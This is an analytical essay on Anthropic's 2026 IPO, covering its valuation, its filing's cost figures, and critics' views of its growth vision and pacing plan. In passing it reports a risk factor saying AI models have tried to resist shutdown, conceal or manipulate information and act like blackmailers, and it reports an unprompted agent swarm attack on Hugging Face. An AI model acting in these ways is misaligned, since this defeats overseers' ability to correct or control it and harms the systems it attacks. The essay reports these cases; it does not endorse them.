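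Cape Fear Advisors, a newsletter by Greg Collins that studies AI companies' filings, estimated how much of Anthropic's price its current sales could justify. It valued those sales at the multiples investors were paying for Alphabet and Meta. At $1.5 trillion, 62% to 69% of the price depended on growth that had not happened yet, and at $2 trillion, 71% to 77% did. The figure was 56% to 65% for Facebook when it went public in 2012 and at most 19% for Google in 2004, so Google's early shareholders kept much more of the gains from its later growth.

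Collins then assumed that, starting a year after the offering, Anthropic would grow as fast as Alphabet did in its best ten years. If next year's revenue is about $193 billion, the higher of Cape Fear's two projections, an investor who buys at a $2 trillion valuation would earn 11.4% to 13.9% a year. If it is about $82 billion, the lower projection, the return would be 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% available on US government bonds. Buying at $1.5 trillion instead would add about 3 percentage points a year to each figure. The growth assumption is generous, because very few companies have ever grown as large as Alphabet, and most promising companies never have a decade like its best one.

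### What the price can show about the vision

Anthropic could justify its offer price by becoming a very large software company. Microsoft took in about $282 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, more than the generous buyer needs from Anthropic in 2030, and Microsoft did not raise the economy's long-run growth rate. The cautious buyer needs $590 billion, about two-fifths of what businesses outside China now spend on software each year, so Anthropic would probably have to take some of the money companies spend on wages.

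Even that need not mean a change on the scale of industrialization. Suppose Anthropic's sales reach $590 billion in 2030, and that is 30% of all AI sales. Total AI sales would then be almost $2 trillion. If each dollar spent on AI raised output by $3, the world would produce about $5.9 trillion more a year, equal to 5% of today's output. Over four years, that would add 1.2 percentage points to annual growth, less than computing added to American productivity growth in its best years. If each dollar raised output by $10, AI would add about 4 points a year. The same share price is consistent with both outcomes, so we can't infer from it which one investors expect.

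Buyers may also think the vision is probably wrong and still pay for the chance that it is right. Someone who gives Anthropic a 90% chance of being worth $700 billion, the middle of PitchBook's base case, and a 10% chance of being worth $8.7 trillion would value it at $1.5 trillion. Raising the smaller chance to about 18% is enough to reach the December value of $2.17 trillion. A formula that solves for a single revenue figure misses this because it assumes the price reflects only one possible future.

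Government bonds are a better guide than Anthropic's shares to whether investors expect the economic growth of 10% to 20% a year that Amodei has discussed. If most people expected to be several times richer in ten years, they would save less now, and companies would compete to borrow for investments with very high returns. Both would push interest rates up. A yield of about 5%, part of which only makes up for inflation, suggests that most investors don't expect such growth within the life of the bond, though they could be wrong.

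Interest rates also affect the share price directly. If the return that buyers require rises from 10% to 11%, the same profits in 2035 are worth about 8% less today. Anthropic's value would fall by more than $100 billion even if expectations about AI stayed the same.

The share price also depends on how many shares are available. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion to the public, only about 8% of the total. Insiders usually agree not to sell for some months after an offering, and *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) names the end of these restrictions as a test for the price. Until then, a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers can set the value of the whole company. Index funds will also buy shares when Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that demand for AI shares far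 exceeds supply. Altman plans to sell some himself in 2027, so he benefits if people believe this, but the small number of Anthropic shares on the market supports his claim.

Anthropic listed in a weak market. American share indexes were at seven-month lows on its first day of trading because of worries about AI, and investors were also uneasy about a change of leadership at Nvidia and public opposition to data centers. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, thought the timing could hardly have been worse. The same company might have sold for more in a calmer month.

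From its low in the last week of November to December 4, Anthropic's fully diluted value rose by about $840 billion, more than half of what the company was worth at the offer price. Investors cannot have learned enough in those days about how AI will compare with electricity to explain a rise that large, though they may have learned something about the company's sales or its next models.

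## How commentators received the vision

Most of the prominent critics of Anthropic's prospectus spent little time on whether AI will change the economy more than electricity did. Some thought the company was selling a religion, and others thought it had told investors too little about the danger or the public too little about the costs. Several asked how Dario Amodei could call for slower progress while selling shares on the promise of fast growth.

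### The charge of faith

Gruber thought the Reuters comparison with industrialization, electricity and the internet was too modest. In his view, the offering makes sense only to someone who believes that Anthropic alone will transform the economy, by winning a race to a "godlike super intelligence" that then takes over the world. He compared this to the rapture, when some Christians expect believers to be carried up to heaven. In November, the titles of Eskow's *The Gospel According to Anthropic* (2026) and d'Ancona's *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (2026) also used religious language.

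Gruber's financial argument has held up poorly. On September 30 he wrote that anyone who believed Anthropic was profitable was as crazy as the company, and that it would feed such claims to the press but never make them in writing. Less than four weeks later, Anthropic reported an operating profit for the second quarter of 2026 in its public filing. Quarterly figures rarely get the full audit that annual accounts do, but shareholders can sue over them. The third-quarter loss shows that the profit was fragile, which is a much milder criticism than Gruber's.

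He also thought Anthropic was growing because it sold compute at a loss, but the costs in the filing don't support this. Parekh went through them with Ram Ahluwalia, founder of the investment firm Lumida Wealth, who worked out what Anthropic spends for every $100 of revenue.

| Cost per $100 of revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $88 | $14.60 |
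| Research and development | $159 | $60 |
| Sales, marketing and administration | $37 | $29 |
| Total | $284 | About $104 |

Revenue grew about 14-fold between the two periods, so total costs grew about fivefold, whereas Gruber said costs were growing faster than revenue. The first row does make Anthropic's finances look better than they are, because it leaves out the computing that free users consume and the fees that cloud partners charge. Parekh reports that some analysts put the cost with these items included at a little under 40% of revenue, which still leaves a good margin on each sale.

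A better version of Gruber's argument would start from the second row. Customers move to a better model within months, so Anthropic can't stop paying for research once it has a good product. That makes the $60 a running cost, like a shop's rent, and the company lost about $4 on every $100 it took in.

Gruber's belief that only one company can win is also doubtful. In *Understanding Anthropic*, Hobart (2026) argues that one firm tends to dominate when a business needs little capital and has strong scale and network effects. Because AI needs enormous amounts of capital, he expects it to support several large competing companies. Cloud computing already supports three, each with at least a tenth of the market. Anthropic's share price doesn't depend on a single winner either. Under generous assumptions, a buyer can justify it even if Anthropic's revenue in 2030 is lower than Microsoft's is now.

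Room for several big companies doesn't guarantee that any of them will make much money. Airlines need a lot of capital too, and they have spent decades competing away their profits. The economist Dean Baker expects something similar in AI. In *Welcome to Anthropic's IPO* (2026), he argues that cheaper AI will be good enough for most businesses and individuals, so too few customers will pay for the best models to cover Anthropic's computing costs. Baker's objection is stronger than Gruber's because it holds even if AI succeeds.

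Gruber has some support in the filing. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it closes the loop in which AI improves AI. If so, Anthropic is describing a race, whether or not it thinks the winner will take over the world.

Amodei also dislikes religious thinking about AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he complained about people who discuss AI's risks in a "quasi-religious way" and demand extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Gruber, however, was objecting to religious thinking about AI's benefits.

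Amodei's better answer is that he is extrapolating from a measured trend. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, points to more than a decade of evidence for scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve as their makers use more computing power. If these laws hold for another year or two, he thinks, powerful AI is likely. Hobart notes that four of Anthropic's seven founders helped write the best-known paper on the subject, published in 2020. It found that a language model's error in predicting text, L, falls with the computing power used to train it, C, roughly as

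L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power therefore cuts the error by about 11%. The trend has held over an enormous range, and a failure would be visible, so believing in it is not much like believing in the rapture. But the formula describes how well a model predicts text, not when it will be as good as a top surgeon or lawyer, let alone when hospitals and law firms will reorganize around it. Amodei has to rely on judgment to forecast those changes.

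### Etzler's paradise

In an essay on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the historian Jill Lepore compared the company's vision to that of John Adolphus Etzler, a German engineer who had emigrated to the United States. In a book published in Pittsburgh in 1833, Etzler promised a paradise within ten years, in which machines powered by sun, wind and sea would do all the work and people would have everything they needed. Readers could buy shares for $20.

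In the 1840s Etzler and his followers raised enough money to try to build the paradise in Venezuela, using machines that did not yet exist. Dozens of settlers died or fell seriously ill from disease and hunger, and Etzler disappeared soon afterwards.

Lepore concedes that Anthropic's technology, unlike Etzler's, works. She also finds the filing restrained compared with what Silicon Valley's investors usually say, and considers Anthropic the most ethically careful of the large AI companies. But she thinks Anthropic and Etzler make a similar offer, a share in a better world for everyone. Amodei's deadline is also similar to Etzler's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, though he says "could" where Etzler gave a guarantee.

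Etzler's book looks more accurate as a forecast of technology now than it did in 1843. Wind and sunlight produce a growing share of the world's electricity, and machines do most of the heavy work in rich countries. But this took far longer than ten years, and his shareholders got nothing from it. His story is weak evidence that Anthropic is wrong about AI, but it shows that investors can lose everything on a prediction that later comes partly true.

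Lepore's other objection is about what progress is for, which productivity figures can't answer. She quotes Henry David Thoreau, who reviewed Etzler's book and mocked him for confusing human happiness with faster and more efficient machines. She also notes that Anthropic tells investors AI can strengthen democracy without really explaining how. The seven founders' voting control gives them a large say in what counts as a benefit to humanity. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which limits their personal wealth without reducing that influence.

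### The charge that Anthropic plays down the danger

Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint to Gruber's, that the filing isn't strange enough. In his reading, Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, so it mentions the risk of extinction briefly and in the passive voice, and treats controlling AI as routine engineering. He thinks it also understates how much it would pay for safety, which might appeal to investors but would mislead them if Anthropic really intends to give up profit.

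Some of the filing is hard to reconcile with this vision. Hobart quotes a risk factor in which Anthropic reports that AI models, including its own, have already made "attempts to resist shutdown, conceal or manipulate information" and have behaved in ways resembling blackmail. He thinks this would once have made a good joke in a science fiction story.

Amodei's essays are blunter, however. Writing in September, he described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The extinction warning in the prospectus does not indicate that the chief executive had such a short time in mind.

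The form of the document explains part of the difference. Lepore found a risk factor that treats even human extinction as a business problem, warning that public worry about such risks could harm Anthropic's reputation and brand even if Claude never causes it. Lawyers would probably have cut anything as vivid as Amodei's essay, but Anthropic wrote its founders' letter in its own voice and could be plainer there.

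The omission is more serious if AI safety is a harder problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with taking costly stands and having a relatively strong safety culture. He thinks Anthropic can probably manage if AI safety mainly requires competent people who care about it. If the technical problems are much harder than that, he expects things to go badly for everyone, including the most careful company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is hopeful and says the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

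### What AI might cost everyone else

Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, accepts that Anthropic has warned its investors thoroughly, but he objects that the warnings cover harm to other people only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. The railway manias led to the prospectus, which protects investors. He thinks AI also needs a "Public Risk Statement" to protect people who never chose to take the risk.

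He would draw on a register of 103 AI harms and risks that he compiled with Oxfam, which records who was harmed and whether a remedy exists. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, Kenyan workers who had to label traumatic material, and a Polish doctor who lost skills by relying on an algorithm. As far as he reports, Anthropic caused none of these harms. A company writing such a statement would have trouble separating the harms it caused from those caused by the industry as a whole.

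The Polish example matters most for the economic vision. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that after Polish clinics began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in about 22% of patients, down from 28% before. The comparison wasn't randomized, so something else may have caused the drop. But if AI does have this effect widely, firms will save money on work and lose the people who can judge its quality. According to Chakravorti, the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions this loss of skill.

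A Public Risk Statement would have to identify who checks the AI's work and state whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Shareholders could use this information too, because the cost of checking reduces the productivity gains customers are paying for. The proposal's weak point is enforcement. Delaware already requires a public benefit corporation to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort more than results. Only stockholders can sue a listed company to enforce the duty behind those reports, and only if together they own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Other people affected by the company's conduct, such as Kenyan data workers, can't sue to enforce it. Unless an outsider audits the new statement, it will probably also describe effort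 more than results.

The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss What Anthropic’s IPO Means for the Economy* (2026) addressed who gets the gains. The institute, a progressive American think tank, asked four specialists in AI policy and labor about the AI industry, which it considers increasingly risky for the financial system, and whether workers could share in the industry's success. It first asked which single change would do most to improve accountability and spread the gains. The options it offered were a different corporate structure, stricter public benefit duties, and public ownership of shares along the lines of a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders.

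If the government had held 10% of Anthropic at the offer price, its stake would have been worth about $150 billion, or roughly $440 for each American, which is very little for someone who loses a career. Public ownership would do more if it covered many AI companies and their shares rose a great deal, which is also when most people would need the money. But it would give the government a financial interest in the growth of companies it is supposed to restrain.

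Critics further to the left consider the offering itself harmful. The World Socialist Web Site's *Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026) reports that the founders are now worth more than $20 billion each. Blakeley (2026), in *Heads they win. Tails you lose*, calls the sale a textbook case of a bubble moving wealth upward before it bursts, as early investors sell to latecomers at high prices.

What Blakeley described has mostly not happened so far, because nearly all the money from the public offering went to the company. She also thought the share price would probably keep falling in the following weeks, but two weeks later it was at a record high. It will be easier to judge her argument fairly once insiders are free to sell their shares.

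### The case for taking the vision seriously

Parekh, who has followed technology industries for four decades, gives the most detailed defense. He says no software in the past 70 years has grown like Claude Code and Cowork. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about 31-fold between the start of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. More than 11,900 customers pay at least $100,000 a year, up from about 950 a year earlier.

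Only about 1,900 of Anthropic's customers pay $1 million or more. Ahluwalia pointed out that the consulting firm McKinsey probably has more clients of that size, and Parekh replied that the number was "nothing", meaning that Anthropic had plenty of room to grow. A skeptic could use the same figure to argue that few companies have yet found a million dollars' worth of work for Claude. It should become clear which of them is right within a year or two, depending on whether today's $100,000 customers spend more.

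Parekh also thinks the loop in which AI helps build AI is already visible in Anthropic's accounts, because the company has more than $6.6 million of revenue per employee. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic passes much of its revenue on to suppliers of compute. At the third quarter's ratio, it would keep less than $3 million per employee. That is still remarkable, but a company that rents machines on a huge scale can have few employees whether or not those machines improve themselves.

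Hobart describes how demand for AI can build on itself. When a programmer uses Claude to write a travel planner or a tool that sorts email, the program often needs an AI model to run. Anthropic earns money once when Claude writes the program and can earn more each time someone uses it. Electricity spread partly in this way, as each new appliance gave households another reason to buy power. Unlike most appliance owners, a programmer can switch suppliers with a few changes to the code, so the repeat business may go to the cheapest supplier.

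These are good reasons to believe that Anthropic has a real business and that demand for AI will keep growing for some time, but they are much weaker evidence for the comparison with industrialization. Even at its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is less than 0.06% of world output, and a company can grow quickly from a small base without changing the economy's growth rate.

Finance professors disagree about whether it is useful to value Anthropic at all. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, valued the company on the path he considered most likely and invited readers to choose their own. He expected both bulls and bears to call him hopelessly wrong. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, thinks valuing a company this young is pointless, because the assumptions matter far more than the mathematics and nobody knows what the AI industry will look like in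 five years. If he is right, his objection applies to confident bears as much as to bulls.

### Calling for a slower pace while selling growth

In September, about two weeks before Reuters reported on the draft prospectus, Amodei wrote that the industry must improve AI more slowly. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and a sharp acceleration in progress since the summer, as AI did more of the building of AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race while preparing to go public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Karpf does not think an AI company should decide how fast AI companies may go, even if Amodei is sincere.

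Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic has committed to this step regardless of what its rivals decide. Next, AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments try to reach an agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic takes the same position in the filing. According to Mowshowitz, it tells investors that it will accept the evaluators even if its rivals do not, but that the other steps have to apply across the industry.

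There is a sound argument for this. If the leading company delays its progress by D months while the next company is L months behind, the best AI in the world arrives later by at most

min(D, L)

because the rival takes the lead once L months have passed. A company can give up its whole business and still buy the world only the length of its lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critique on the forum LessWrong, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when it matters. Agreements between competitors to slow down can also break antitrust law, which is why Amodei says that some of this coordination needs government support.

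The position is still convenient, because it lets Anthropic keep racing until its rivals agree to stop, and they can use the same reasoning to keep racing until Anthropic does. CA23 believes the company's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and only then pause for safety research. With a lead of under a month, the pause would be very short. CA23 also gives two arguments in the company's favor: commercial success brings influence over policy, and Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

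On November 30, less than two weeks after the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic, acting alone, would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He called this a small first step and an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

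Häggström has the stronger argument here. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. At 14 days per model, Anthropic would need 26 new frontier models to gain one year, even if each wait stopped all progress. It wouldn't, because older models can still be used for the research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but believes that making the risk very small would take many years. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

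Amodei admits to a tension in Anthropic's approach, because a leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety but also speeds up the whole field. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports critics' view that public shareholders will test Anthropic's commitment. At the opening bell, Amodei said that an "obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start. The founders' control worries Lepore, but it helps Amodei on this point because ordinary shareholders can't vote to make the company go faster.

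The compute contracts put more pressure on Anthropic than its shareholders do. It has to pay for them even if it releases fewer models, and its revenue depends heavily on new ones. If it slowed down alone, it would lose customers. If every company slowed down, customers would have no better models to switch to, and each model would sell for longer. An industry-wide slowdown would cost Anthropic much less than slowing down alone, and might even increase its profits. Amodei's offer is easier to believe for that reason, though it is also less of a sacrifice.

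The laws Anthropic supports will be the best evidence of Amodei's sincerity. His November essay proposes legislation with outside testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which the prospectus calls "closing the loop". Anthropic's earlier lobbying was less impressive. Mowshowitz judged a leaked draft of its preferred bill not clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

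The speed limit also conflicts with what Anthropic tells investors. The company's plan for staying ahead of its rivals depends on AI taking over AI research, yet Amodei now wants a law that would stop any company from handing that research over completely. Anthropic could accept such a law because it would bind its rivals too. But the forecasts of explosive growth assume that AI takes over research with little delay, so if the law passes, the economy will probably change more slowly than Amodei envisions.
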